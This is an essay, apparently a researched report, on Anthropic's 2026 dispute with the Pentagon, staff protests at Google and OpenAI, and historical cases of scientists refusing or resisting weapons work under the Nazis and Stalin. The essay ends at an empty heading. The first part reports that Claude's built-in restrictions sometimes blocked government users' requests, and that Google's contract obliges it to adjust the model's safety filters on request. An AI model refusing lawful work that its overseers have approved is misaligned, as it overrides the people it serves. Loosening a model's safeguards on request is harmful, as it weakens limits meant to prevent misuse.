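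Anthropic did not object to military work in general. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), citing a later court opinion, reports that the company had loosened its terms for national security customers but still banned "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans." Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values.

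In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts. On February 24 he told Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei to accept such terms within three days. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) lists the threats that came with the deadline: the Pentagon would cancel a $200 million contract, label Anthropic a supply chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude anyway. The last two threats are hard to reconcile, since the label implies that Claude is a danger and using the Act implies that the military needs it.

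Anthropic refused on February 26. Hegseth formally declared it a supply chain risk on March 3, and on March 6 the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. At first Hegseth also said military contractors must stop using Claude even for unrelated business, but he later dropped that demand.

The Pentagon argued that a commercial company should not decide how the armed forces use their tools in wartime. It also had practical complaints. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that the Pentagon and Anthropic had disagreed about whether the contract barred its use in a military operation then under way. A commander has good reason to worry about software that might decline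 a task in the middle of an operation. The complaints also show that the refusals had a noticeable effect, which matters to anyone hoping that a model's training will act as a safeguard.

On September 10 Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. The 180-day deadline had passed on September 2, so the move was a few weeks late. The work on Palantir's Maven system had switched months earlier. Michael said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, much faster than either. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and no public comparison exists to check his claims against.

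The Pentagon therefore took about seven months to replace a supplier on which it said it had depended entirely. That is long enough to matter to a leader with a deadline, but the Pentagon had a model to use throughout. Anthropic had refused new terms but had not switched off the models it had already supplied, so the department could keep using Claude while it installed the alternatives.

Anthropic's management made the decision to refuse. When a company refuses, it withholds its product and the labor of its whole staff at once, and no engineer has to guess how many colleagues will join. But a few executives make that decision and can reverse it, and the government knows exactly whom to punish. Employees at the other AI companies were trying to influence executives who wanted to sign.

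### OpenAI's deal and the staff letters

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the action against Anthropic. It accepted use for all lawful purposes but said the deal ruled out domestic mass surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. Some analysts thought the contract's wording left wide loopholes.

That February, about 800 Google employees and 100 OpenAI employees signed a joint letter supporting Anthropic's position, and over 100 people at DeepMind signed another letter opposing the use of their work for weapons. Several leading researchers from Google and OpenAI later joined a legal brief supporting Anthropic. This was unusual because Anthropic was a competitor, and their employers stood to gain business from its loss.

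OpenAI faced the strongest reaction. Nolan reports that customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it. So staff and customers could still win concessions on the terms, though OpenAI kept the contract.

Each company that signed made it easier for the next to sign, as in Falk and colleagues' experiment with students who chose in turn. OpenAI and xAI had signed before Google did, and a Google researcher told Nolan that Google seemed to hope people had moved on after the anger at OpenAI. On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including Google, OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft. Microsoft had filed a brief supporting Anthropic weeks earlier.

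As with Maven, one company's refusal was unlikely to be enough. At a minimum, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI would all have had to refuse.

### The litigation

The Pentagon had based the designation on two statutes that different courts review, so Anthropic brought two cases. CCIA, a technology trade association, describes both cases in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), which criticizes the Pentagon's victory.

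In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27 on all but one of its claims. She found that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation resting on an "empty invocation of national security." Under the ruling, the Pentagon could still reject Anthropic's terms and choose another supplier, but it could not use other government powers to punish the company for refusing (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

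On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, decided the other case for the Pentagon, two to one, under a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains. Anthropic argued that Congress had written the law to stop hostile states and saboteurs, and that an American company with openly stated contract terms was neither. The majority held that the law covers what a supplier does, whatever its motive. It also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term, not because of the company's political views.

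Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as dealing with deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She warned that the majority's reading would make any contractor a security risk if it were able and willing to enforce limits that the department considers unreasonable. If the ruling stands, even a supplier outside the AI industry could face the same exclusion for openly refusing to leave out an authorization check as for secretly planting a defect.

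On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Its petition argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of late November, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case, and Claude remained excluded under the 2018 law.

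### Google's classified contract

On April 27, 2026, more than 580 Google employees sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse all classified military work. Over 20 of them were directors or vice presidents. About a third of the signers withheld their names for fear of retaliation. By late that night, staff had begun to learn from press reports and private messages that Google had already signed an agreement.

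The Pentagon keeps classified networks separate from the internet, so a company that installs a model there cannot see what users ask it or what they do with the answers. The letter's main argument was that Google could therefore avoid contributing to autonomous weapons or mass surveillance only by rejecting all classified work. Otherwise, the signers wrote, such uses might occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them."

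Google's contract allows "any lawful government purpose." It also states that the model is not intended, and should not be used, for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Nolan that this wording is not legally binding. Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions and must help adjust the model's safety settings and filters when the government asks.

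| | Autonomous weapons | Domestic mass surveillance | The model's built-in limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's terms, which the Pentagon rejected | Banned | Banned | Set by Anthropic, and sometimes blocked government requests |
| OpenAI's deal, partly published | Banned, according to OpenAI | Some kinds apparently banned by contract | No known duty to remove them |
| Google's deal, as reported | "Should not" occur without human oversight | "Should not" occur without human oversight | Google must help change them on request |

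The duty to adjust filters may matter most for a replacement weapon, because a contract like this would require the supplier to help a leader whose model refused the work. The Intercept reported in September 2026 that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for a model designed to rarely refuse requests.

Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military and would continue to do so. Hassabis told an interviewer that companies needed to work with governments because the world had become more dangerous and nobody could take the success of democratic values for granted. He said Google's test was whether the benefits substantially outweighed the risk of harm. These are serious reasons for supplying a democratic military, but they do not explain why Google accepted weaker limits than OpenAI had. Fear of being treated like Anthropic might explain it, and Nolan notes that Google could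 point to the legal and business risks of refusing.

### A union and several resignations

Some DeepMind staff in London had started organizing before the contract. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that about 300 of them were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union, partly because Google had dropped its weapons pledge. In 2026 DeepMind staff voted to unionize, and organizers proposed "research strikes," in which researchers would withhold their work while keeping their jobs.

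A research strike could put more pressure on Google than a petition does. Gemini, the company's main AI product, competes with rivals that release new models every few weeks, so even a short delay would be expensive. But a strike would not take away the version the Pentagon already has. Strikers would threaten Google's commercial position in the hope that Google would change its military contracts, an indirect form of pressure like that in Galtung's chain of nonviolence.

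Collins (2026), in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, reports that a Google director resigned in June over the Pentagon contracts. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer, stopped working the day after the deal became public, using sick leave and vacation, and resigned in October. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reports that she joined in 2023 and first worked on AI for routing electricity through power grids. She began to question the company because of Nimbus, and by the time she left, she no longer believed its technology would benefit society overall.

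EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026), citing the BBC, adds that the AI researcher Andreas Kirsch resigned earlier that month because he considered Google's oversight of military and classified uses inadequate. The BBC said other staff had left or were preparing to leave, but did not say how many. Google replied that it checks public-sector contracts against its policies and AI principles and gives employees ways to raise concerns. The contract was still in place nearly six months after Liguori stopped working.

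### Alex Turner's bet on one person

Alex Turner, then a research scientist at DeepMind, had decided in January that petitions were a waste of effort. Google had ignored a large one about its work for immigration agencies, and Turner thought it would not care much if 100 ordinary research engineers quit. But because AI teams depend on a few stars, Turner thought that losing ten of them, or even one, might be enough to make Google care.

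Turner chose Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of Gemini, who had signed a 2018 pledge not to support the development of lethal autonomous weapons. Dean met at least three of the four conditions for a veto: he was hard to replace, he knew roughly what the contract would permit, and he could easily bear the consequences of refusing because he was rich and famous enough to find another job immediately. If his departure alone would have been too much for Google, he could have blocked the contract by himself.

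Turner campaigned by posting arguments in an internal discussion channel and privately approaching people who reacted with a heart. About 250 people signed a petition asking Dean to stop any deal that lacked limits on weapons and surveillance. Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for a seven-person review body to advise the chief scientist on military contracts. Several senior employees signaled that they would take a stand if Dean did. In March Dean signed the legal brief supporting Anthropic, and he and Turner met for lunch. Turner later sent the proposal to Hassabis, who passed it to policy staff, but Turner never received an assessment.

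Turner infers that Dean probably never threatened to leave Google, because Turner thinks such a threat would have produced at least one binding term, and there was none. Dean may have pressed Pichai privately and failed. Dean left Google in the summer to found a company with three colleagues. According to a press report, they wanted the fun and freedom of a startup. No public evidence connects his departure with the Pentagon.

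According to the same report, Pichai tried in several meetings to keep the four from leaving, so Turner was probably right about who was hard to replace. The weakness was relying on one person's willingness to act. The senior colleagues had what Granovetter would call thresholds of one, so none of them had a reason to act until someone else refused first. If any of five people could have stopped the contract alone, and each had an independent 30 percent chance of threatening to quit, the chance of at least one threat would have been 83 percent. But few companies have five people like Dean, and those they have are usually friends and colleagues who influence one another.

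Turner's account does not settle whether a few stars have more leverage than a hundred engineers, because neither group is known to have threatened to leave together. It is also one participant's view of other people's motives. Turner does not quote private conversations without permission and warns that readers cannot verify the essay's descriptions of those conversations. The people the essay criticizes might tell the story differently, and Turner knew of one senior person who worked hard against the deal from inside.

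Even a successful threat would have stopped only Google's participation. Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected the proposed limits and that xAI would still have supplied its models. The hope was that a second refusal, from a company as large as Google, would make it easier for others to refuse.

### Signs that the protests had some effect

In March 2026 the New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had left Maven in 2018 after staff protests. The signatures on the brief for Anthropic added to their concern that it might leave again. Google still got its contract a month later. A customer worried that a supplier's staff will rebel may also ask for terms that protect it if they do. Google's promise to adjust filters on request would provide such protection, though nothing public shows why the Pentagon wanted it.

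Google's withdrawal from a drone contest is better evidence that a company can still refuse weapons work. The Pentagon was offering $100 million in prizes for technology to control swarms of autonomous drones by voice. Google's entry was among those selected, but the company pulled out on February 11. It officially cited a lack of resources, but according to records seen by Bloomberg, the decision followed an internal ethics review.

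The review came before the April letter, so the letter cannot have caused it. Earlier protests may have helped, since the Maven dispute led Google to adopt its AI principles. The reviewers could also learn from the contest's rules what the technology was for, an advantage the signers of the April letter lacked. Google's withdrawal removed one entrant, and the others could continue.

### Why employees had less leverage

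The April letter eventually drew about 1,000 signatures, roughly half a percent of the workforce of Google's parent company, compared with 5 percent of Google's employees who signed over Maven in 2018. Fear of losing a job after the industry's layoffs explains part of the decline, and a former Google employee told Nolan that companies also hoped AI might replace engineers. Employees who sign a protest letter while the workforce is shrinking may reasonably expect to be among the first dismissed in the next round of cuts.

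Many people also did not know there was a letter to sign. The researcher who spoke to Nolan said some colleagues had not heard of it. Besides the mailing lists, Google had closed its internal social network, and it never clearly told staff about the contract. Turner worked around these limits by finding supporters through heart reactions, but this was slow and worked only among people who read the same channel.

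Rival suppliers weakened arguments based on scarcity. In 2018 Google could believe it was giving up a small contract that others would take. By 2026 it could see that refusing would send the work to OpenAI and xAI and might also bring a designation like Anthropic's. Much more money was also at stake. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request included $54.6 billion for its autonomous warfare group alone.

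These changes happened together, so it is hard to say which mattered most. The timing points most clearly to the threat of government punishment, since Google signed within two months of Anthropic's designation. But Google had dropped its weapons pledge a year earlier and was already supplying Gemini for unclassified Pentagon work, so its managers were moving toward military contracts before anyone threatened them.

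### When the makers cannot see the use

General-purpose models also remove an option that objectors used to have, which was to move off the military project. Microsoft could offer to move an employee off the headset because the headset had its own team. DeepMind has no equivalent team for a military Gemini. An engineer who makes Gemini better at writing code improves it for both hospitals and targeting cells, and can avoid contributing to its military use only by no longer improving Gemini. Liguori faced this problem even though she worked on power grids.

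The makers of a general-purpose model may finish their work before anyone has chosen its use, whereas compartmentalization hides a purpose that somebody already knows. On a classified network, even their chief executive may never learn what the use was. Amodei said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in an American strike on an Iranian girls' school. Anthropic had insisted on limits that Google gave up, but those limits did not let it see how the customer used its model.

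Today's large models are too slow and too big to run on a small drone, as the Google researcher told Nolan, so a leader could not simply load Gemini into a replacement weapon. A leader would more likely use a model to write software. A model that does this well could help a few loyal staff produce targeting code that once took a large team, or remove an authorization check from existing code. The thousands of people who trained the model would have no chance to refuse. The decision would fall to the few who typed the request, and to the model itself if its training still allowed it to decline.

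## The historical record: scientists and engineers in Nazi Germany

Scientists and engineers in Nazi Germany who refused work risked not only their jobs, as protesting employees at Google and Microsoft did, but also arrest or being sent to the front. Germany never built an atomic bomb, and some of its physicists later said they had deliberately held back. It did build the V-2 rocket, using willing engineers and enslaved workers.

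### The uranium project

Otto Hahn and Lise Meitner discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, in 1938. Several physicists wrote to officials about its military uses without pressure from the German army, and in September 1939 the army's weapons department, Army Ordnance, took over the research, according to Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*. Army Ordnance also released drafted physicists from military service.

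Werner Heisenberg, who had won a Nobel Prize for helping create quantum mechanics, was the project's most famous member. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker helped him with theory, and the chemist Paul Harteck oversaw uranium separation. A bomb needed either uranium 235, a rare form that is very hard to separate from ordinary uranium, or plutonium, which the scientists could make only in a nuclear reactor.

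According to PBS, Germany was winning quickly until late 1941 and did not need a new weapon. When the war became one of attrition, Army Ordnance asked its scientists for the first time when it could expect a bomb. They replied that one was possible in principle but would take enormous resources and could not be ready soon. In February 1942, Heisenberg told officials that fission could produce "an explosive of quite unimaginable force" (Noll, 2013, *An Explosive of Quite Unimaginable Force*).

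That June the researchers told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that they would need at least three to five years to build a bomb with the resources they had. The government decided against an industrial effort, and research continued on a small scale, mostly toward a reactor. The estimate looks honest, because the United States expanded its own program at about the same time and still needed three years, even with the Manhattan Project's huge workforce.

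### What the scientists said at Farm Hall

The British held ten German scientists from July 1945 to January 1946 at Farm Hall, an English country house with microphones hidden in the walls. The *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*, from German History in Documents and Images, covers August 6 and 7, when the scientists learned about Hiroshima. Heisenberg at first refused to believe the news.

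Later that evening Weizsäcker suggested that they had failed to build a bomb because the physicists objected on moral grounds. He thought they could have succeeded if all of them had hoped for a German victory. Hahn said he didn't believe that, but was thankful they had failed. Erich Bagge, a younger physicist who had worked on separating uranium, told a colleague that Weizsäcker's explanation might be true of Weizsäcker himself but was not true of all of them.

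Heisenberg gave several explanations for why the German scientists had not built a bomb. He said he was glad at the bottom of his heart that they had worked on a reactor instead. He also said they would not have had the "moral courage" to ask the government for 120,000 workers in 1942, and that the state trusted scientists so little that they would have struggled to get a bomb approved even if they had wanted one. Harteck said that one line of research would have needed about a hundred people, and he could not get them.

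Bagge thought that if Germany had spent ten billion marks on a bomb and failed, the physicists would have been executed. If others felt the same way, fear of punishment may have hurt the regime by discouraging scientists from proposing ambitious projects.

Within two days of hearing the news, the ten had agreed on a memorandum stating that a bomb had not seemed feasible with the technical means available in Germany. One of them, the physicist Max von Laue, later called the agreed version the *Lesart*, or interpretation, according to Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (2022). The British transcribed only the passages they thought important, reused the recording discs, and kept most of the text only in English translation. Readers have since found quotations in the transcripts to support almost any view of the scientists.

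### Did the physicists hold back on purpose?

In *Brighter than a Thousand Suns* (1956), the journalist Robert Jungk portrayed the German physicists as deliberately keeping the bomb from Hitler. He relied partly on interviews with Heisenberg and Weizsäcker, and later called the book an example of wishful thinking. Thomas Powers renewed the argument in *Heisenberg's War* (1993), which credits Heisenberg with denying Hitler the bomb.

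The best support for this view is that Heisenberg seems never to have worked out the physics of a bomb properly. Gottstein notes that he refrained from precisely calculating the critical mass, the smallest amount of material that will sustain a chain reaction. *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)* quotes Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work on the American bomb. Bethe concluded from Heisenberg's remarks to colleagues at Farm Hall that Heisenberg lacked critical information he could have derived if he had tried.

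Others take the same gap as evidence of error. Samuel Goudsmit, the physicist who led the Allied mission to find the German scientists, argued in 1947 that they had not understood how a bomb would work and invented a moral excuse afterward. The historian Paul Lawrence Rose also thought Heisenberg had made a basic scientific mistake, and judged him far more harshly as a servant of the regime.

But ignorance cannot be the whole explanation. Heisenberg's February 1942 talk, published with an introduction by the historian David Cassidy as *A Lecture on Bomb Physics* (1995), shows that he understood the basics of how to obtain the explosive. An army report from the same period put the critical mass at roughly 10 to 100 kilograms, comparable to the figure the Americans were using.

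The historian Mark Walker concluded in 1989 that Germany did not build an atomic bomb because officials and scientists believed nobody could finish one before the end of a war they expected to win soon. He attributed the outcome to neither conscience nor a mistake, and found that the scientists did not conspire to prevent a bomb. Reed (2025), reviewing Walker's later book in *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, also lists infighting, low priority and Allied attacks as obstacles. Reed thinks Walker overrates how much the Germans knew about bomb physics compared with the Allies, but agrees that the chance of a German bomb was always remote.

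A physicist who works slowly on principle and one who is short of staff may both finish late, so historians can't tell them apart by the result alone. A wartime letter stating the intention would be good evidence of restraint. So would an estimate that its author knew to be false, or proof that the scientists had turned down resources because of what the bomb would do. Historians have found nothing conclusive of this kind, but that doesn't rule out restraint, since anyone obstructing a weapon in a police state would have been foolish to write it down. Bagge complained in the original version of his diary that some of the best physicists did nothing to support work on uranium 235, but they may have been indifferent, busy with their own research, or convinced that the method would fail.

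The reactor is a better test because the physicists, by their own account, wanted to build one and still had not got it working by the end of the war. A weapon was much more demanding, so their failure to build one hardly needs a moral explanation. Walker's account therefore fits the evidence best, although individual scientists may well have been relieved by the decision or worked less hard because of their doubts.

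Nobody in the German nuclear project is known to have refused an order to build a bomb, because the government never gave one. But the physicists could influence whether it would give that order. Few people outside the project could check their estimate, so a falsely pessimistic one might have stopped the bomb as effectively as a true one did. Engineers asked to build a replacement weapon could also give a falsely pessimistic estimate, but a leader who has seen armed drones in use will not believe that they are impossible to build.

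### The engineers who built the V-2

The V-2, the first large ballistic missile, received the money and priority that the uranium project lacked. In late 1932 the army arranged for Wernher von Braun, a 20-year-old engineering student who dreamed of traveling into space, to write a secret dissertation on rockets. In *How Much Did Wernher von Braun Know*, the historian Michael Neufeld says that von Braun had 400 people working for him at 25 and 5,000 at 30. The missile made its first successful flight in October 1942 from Peenemünde, the army's research center on the Baltic coast.

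Petersen (2005), in *Engineering Consent*, found that only a fraction of the center's middle and lower-ranking employees were committed Nazis. Professional ambition, military pressure, fear and the habits of a close-knit community kept the rest working. They came to believe that their missile was essential to their nation's survival in the war, and that other people's suffering mattered much less. Petersen calls their dedication "transpolitical," meaning it could have served many different kinds of government. Engineers may therefore work for a leader whose politics they don't share, if the technical problem is interesting and the work seems patriotic.

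Engineers at Peenemünde also helped bring in enslaved workers. In April 1943 Arthur Rudolph, the chief engineer of its production plants, visited an aircraft factory that used concentration camp prisoners and enthusiastically adopted the idea, according to the White Sands Missile Range Museum's *Von Braun, the V-2, and Slave Labor* (2020).

After British bombers attacked Peenemünde that August, Hitler ordered production underground. The SS, which ran the concentration camps, sent prisoners to enlarge tunnels near the town of Nordhausen. The tunnels became the Mittelwerk factory, and its camp, Dora, grew into the Mittelbau-Dora camp system. Neufeld (2020), in *“Wonder Weapons” and Slave Labor*, attributes at least 10,000 deaths there to the V-2, about twice as many as the missile killed when fired. Most of those who died in the first winter had been digging and fitting out the tunnels.

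### Sabotage at Mittelbau-Dora

Imprisoned French and Belgian resistance fighters did most of the semi-skilled work on the missile. Few workforces have had a stronger reason to sabotage a weapon, and some prisoners tried. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Mittelbau Main Camp* describes these attempts as mostly individual. The SS hanged prisoners for sabotage, often with little proof.

The missiles often failed, apparently because the design was full of technical problems and the army had rushed it into production, rather than because of sabotage. Those faults made deliberate damage easier to hide, but they also meant that guards could treat any defect as sabotage and hang a prisoner for a problem that an engineer might have caused.

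Between 5,000 and 6,000 prisoners worked on the assembly line alongside 2,000 to 3,000 German civilians, so supervision was close. Threats alone evidently did not produce good enough work. The company supplied shoes and paid bonuses that prisoners could spend at the camp canteen, and in June 1944 its directors had to forbid German employees from beating or stabbing the prisoners. The factory never reached its target of 900 missiles a month, but it made 600 to 700 a month from September 1944.

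Collective resistance was much more dangerous. In November 1944 the Gestapo, the secret police, arrested and tortured the camp's informal resistance leaders over an alleged plot for an uprising. In the last days of the camp, the SS shot the German Communists among them who had survived the torture.

The prisoners at Mittelbau-Dora wanted Germany to lose, but under coercion they built thousands of working missiles. They were following a design that willing engineers had already completed. A leader might similarly be able to force unwilling workers to assemble drones, but the factory is much weaker evidence about whether threats could make an unwilling engineer design the arming logic well.

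### What refusal cost

Few documented cases exist of scientists or engineers declining war work in Nazi Germany, and Laue's is the clearest. He took no part in the uranium research, although most researchers at his institute did, and Walker, in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, calls him the "odd man out" at Farm Hall. He apparently suffered no serious punishment. But he was a Nobel laureate of about 60, too old for the army to want him. A younger physicist who gave up war work might have lost his exemption from military service and gone to the front. Others may have declined quietly and left no record, so historians cannot say how typical Laue was.

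In March 1944 Georg Thomas and Ludwig Szymczak, two prisoners at Dora, took a much greater risk by refusing to carry out an execution. Both were German Communists who held administrative posts in the camp. The SS locked them up and briefly gave the senior post to a prisoner with a criminal record. It later released them into the barracks, but the Gestapo arrested both again in November when it broke up the resistance leadership.

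Von Braun's experience shows how little an engineer had to say to be in danger. In March 1944 the Gestapo arrested him, his brother and two colleagues, apparently for saying while drunk that Germany would probably lose and that their main task was to build a spaceship. The National WWII Museum's *Wernher von Braun and the Nazi Rocket Program* (2019) reports that Speer and von Braun's army superior, Walter Dornberger, had to rescue them. His value to the program probably helped save him, but he did not use that leverage to object to the camp. Neufeld told Tedeschi that by then von Braun was in no position to quit and didn't want to.

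Refusing had been easier before joining a secret weapons program. Heisenberg never joined the Nazi Party, while von Braun, who worked inside such a program, joined both the party and the SS under pressure that was harder to resist there. Many of the people most likely to object had already left, because the government began dismissing Jewish scientists and political opponents in 1933. An engineer who doubts a weapon's purpose may therefore find it much safer to turn down the job than to leave once the work is secret and urgent.

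Topf and Sons, a family firm in Erfurt, shows that people could also do terrible work without being threatened. Its engineers designed the ovens for the Auschwitz crematoria and the ventilation for the gas chambers. In DW's *The German company that enabled the Holocaust* (2020), the historian Annegret Schüle says that nobody forced the company to build the ovens and that it competed for the orders. According to Hudson's *Auschwitz oven builders scrutinized at exhibition*, the owners faced no personal risk in declining, and the camp business was only about 2 percent of turnover. Erinnerungsort Topf & Söhne's *Topf & Sons as Partners of the SS* reports that Kurt Prüfer, the engineer on whom that business depended, resigned over his pay in February 1941. The owners could have let him go and stopped working for the SS, but they gave him a raise. His superior and rival Fritz Sander later proposed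 an even larger oven on his own initiative. Heinrich Messing, a fitter and a Communist, could at least have delayed the installation at Auschwitz, but he finished ahead of schedule. Van Baar and Huisman's *The Ovenbuilders of the Holocaust* (2012) finds that ordinary causes of corporate crime, such as internal competition and the gradual acceptance of wrongdoing as normal, also applied at Topf, though the Nazi regime strongly shaped the firm's motives and opportunities.

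### Why they worked, and what they said afterward

Ambition is the best-supported explanation, because it appears in the wartime conduct of von Braun, Prüfer and Sander as well as in later accounts. Von Braun's ambition to build large rockets required an army's budget, and he grew more sympathetic to the regime as it paid for them. At Topf, the sums were too small to explain much, and rivalry between the engineers seems to have mattered more.

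Patriotism kept people working even when they disliked the government. Heisenberg said at Farm Hall that Walther Gerlach, who administered the uranium research from late 1943, disapproved of Nazi crimes but could not forget that he was working for Germany. Hahn said he loved his country too, and for that reason had hoped it would lose. Patriotism could therefore lead people to opposite conclusions, so a leader cannot count on it once engineers see the government as the country's enemy.

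Drafted physicists and a few Topf employees benefited from exemption from the front. It is hard to know how many stayed for that reason, because people rarely recorded it. Fear better explains why engineers did not protest about the camps late in the war than why they joined weapons programs. Most of the engineers in these cases had started before anyone threatened them, and the government could usually get what it wanted by offering resources and interesting work.

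Much of the testimony about motives comes from after the defeat, when the witnesses had strong reasons to present their motives favorably. Because the physicists had not built a bomb, they could say they had not wanted one. In 1957 Bagge and a colleague published a version of his Farm Hall diary, edited to suggest that nobody had thought seriously about building a bomb. That year eighteen West German scientists, including Heisenberg and Weizsäcker, publicly refused to work on nuclear weapons for their own government. The Deutsches Museum notes that this refusal made Jungk's story of wartime restraint more believable. But refusing a democratic government in peacetime is weak evidence of what the same men had done under Hitler.

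Engineers whose products had worked could not claim to have held back, so they pleaded ignorance or lack of choice. Rudolph wrote in 1985 that he had learned "to my horror" that the underground factory would use slave labor, but he had welcomed the same practice at Peenemünde in 1943. Von Braun left the prisoners almost entirely out of the story he told Americans in the 1950s. The US government, which was competing with the Soviet Union for German specialists, helped keep his past quiet.

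In April 1945, Ludwig Topf and his firm's works council agreed on what to say if investigators came. According to Erinnerungsort Topf & Söhne's *Preservation of Evidence*, they would say that the company had supplied only standard ovens and had been obeying orders. In September 1942, Sander had written to the owners urging them to patent his new oven before a competitor could. That letter is better evidence of why he did the work, because he wrote it when he expected to win a contract and had no reason to claim that anyone had forced him.

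## The historical record: coerced scientists in the Soviet Union and Iraq

At Mittelbau-Dora, threats made prisoners assemble missiles that other people had designed. In the Soviet Union, Stalin's government threatened the designers themselves. Its police made imprisoned engineers design military aircraft, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, ran its atomic bomb project. Iraq's government later jailed two of the country's leading nuclear scientists. One refused to work on a bomb, and the other led the program after his release.

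### Kapitsa leaves the bomb project

The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa had worked at Cambridge for 13 years when Soviet officials stopped him from returning there after a visit home in 1934. They built him an institute in Moscow and bought his Cambridge equipment. After Hiroshima, Stalin put him on the nine-member committee that ran the bomb project under Beria.

Within weeks Kapitsa was asking to leave. He complained to Stalin on October 3, 1945, that Beria did not respect scientists. He wrote again on November 25, comparing Beria to a conductor who waves the baton without understanding the score, and said Stalin should show Beria the letter.

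People in the West later saw Kapitsa's departure as a moral stand against nuclear weapons. The historian David Holloway, writing in The New York Review of Books in 1990, found no support for that in Kapitsa's letters. Kapitsa objected to Beria's management and to copying the Americans when there might be a cheaper route. Kozhevnikov (1991), in *Piotr Kapitza and Stalin's government*, suspects that the resignation was a bid for more power, since Kapitsa also proposed requiring a scientist's signature on administrators' orders.

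Stalin released Kapitsa from the committee that December. Beria then asked permission to arrest him, and Stalin reportedly answered, "I will remove him for you, but don't you touch him." Kapitsa's assistant, in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Pavel Rubinin (Peter Kapitza's assistant)* (1992), said the story came from a general who was in the room, and that Stalin considered Kapitsa too famous in the West to arrest. A commission that included three of Kapitsa's scientific opponents condemned his method of producing oxygen, and in August 1946 Stalin dismissed Kapitsa from his institute. Kapitsa did experiments at his country house for years and got the institute back only in 1955, after Stalin's death and Beria's fall from power.

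The project hardly suffered. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway says more than 600,000 people were working on it in some way by 1951, most in mining and construction. The project's scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, also had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for the Soviet Union. Kurchatov and Yulii Khariton, who ran the weapons laboratory, copied that design because they were in a hurry, and their bomb worked in August 1949.

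Espionage made Soviet physicists easier to replace, though few of them knew it. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), Kurchatov passed on what the spies had found by suggesting promising ideas in seminars. A government probably already has the designs of the weapons it is replacing, so a leader who wants a replacement would not need spies.

### Landau does as little as possible

Lev Landau, a theoretical physicist at Kapitsa's institute, had more reason than most to fear the police, who arrested him in April 1938 and held him for a year, until Kapitsa vouched for him in a letter to Beria. After the war, Landau's group did calculations for the first Soviet atomic bomb and then for the first hydrogen bomb, which physicists called the Sloika, or layer cake.

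Bukovsky Archive's *Landau on Hungary and Bolshevik fascism* (2017) is an unverified translation of a KGB report on what informers and hidden microphones picked up. According to the report, Landau described himself as "an educated slave" and in 1952 was determined to do as little weapons work as he could. He thought a reasonable person should stay out of it, but that every refusal "should be done very carefully." Secret work gave him some influence, and in January 1953, during an antisemitic campaign, he told a friend that he would do only pure science if his papers did not identify him as Jewish.

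Landau did excellent work under coercion. A passage from *The World of Andrei Sakharov*, reposted in *Landau, Sakharov, and thermonuclear instabilities* (2019), recounts that existing methods would have taken years to calculate how the "layer cake" bomb would explode. Landau's group invented a new method and finished the calculation by hand. The group also dealt with the problem of instability, in which small errors in a long step-by-step calculation can grow until the answer bears no relation to the real explosion. A second group, set up as a safeguard, denied that this problem existed. *L D Landau in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Kiselev, 2008), which draws on archival documents, also describes Landau's contribution as important.

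Threats can therefore get first-rate answers out of someone who hates the work, at least when the problem is well defined and interesting. Landau may have withheld initiative. He solved the problems officials gave him, while the idea for the layer cake came from Andrei Sakharov, who believed in the project. But Landau might not have had an idea for a bomb even if he had tried. Unwilling engineers who withheld only initiative would also do little to protect an authorization check, because removing one is a well-defined task that needs no new idea.

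Landau stopped this work once the danger had passed. His colleague Isaak Khalatnikov recalled that after Stalin died in March 1953, Landau said he was no longer afraid and would do no more of it. When the minister in charge invited him back in 1955, Landau politely avoided returning. He agreed to discuss the work occasionally, but told an informer that there would be no discussions. The Soviet Union tested a far more powerful type of hydrogen bomb that November.

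### Why others worked willingly

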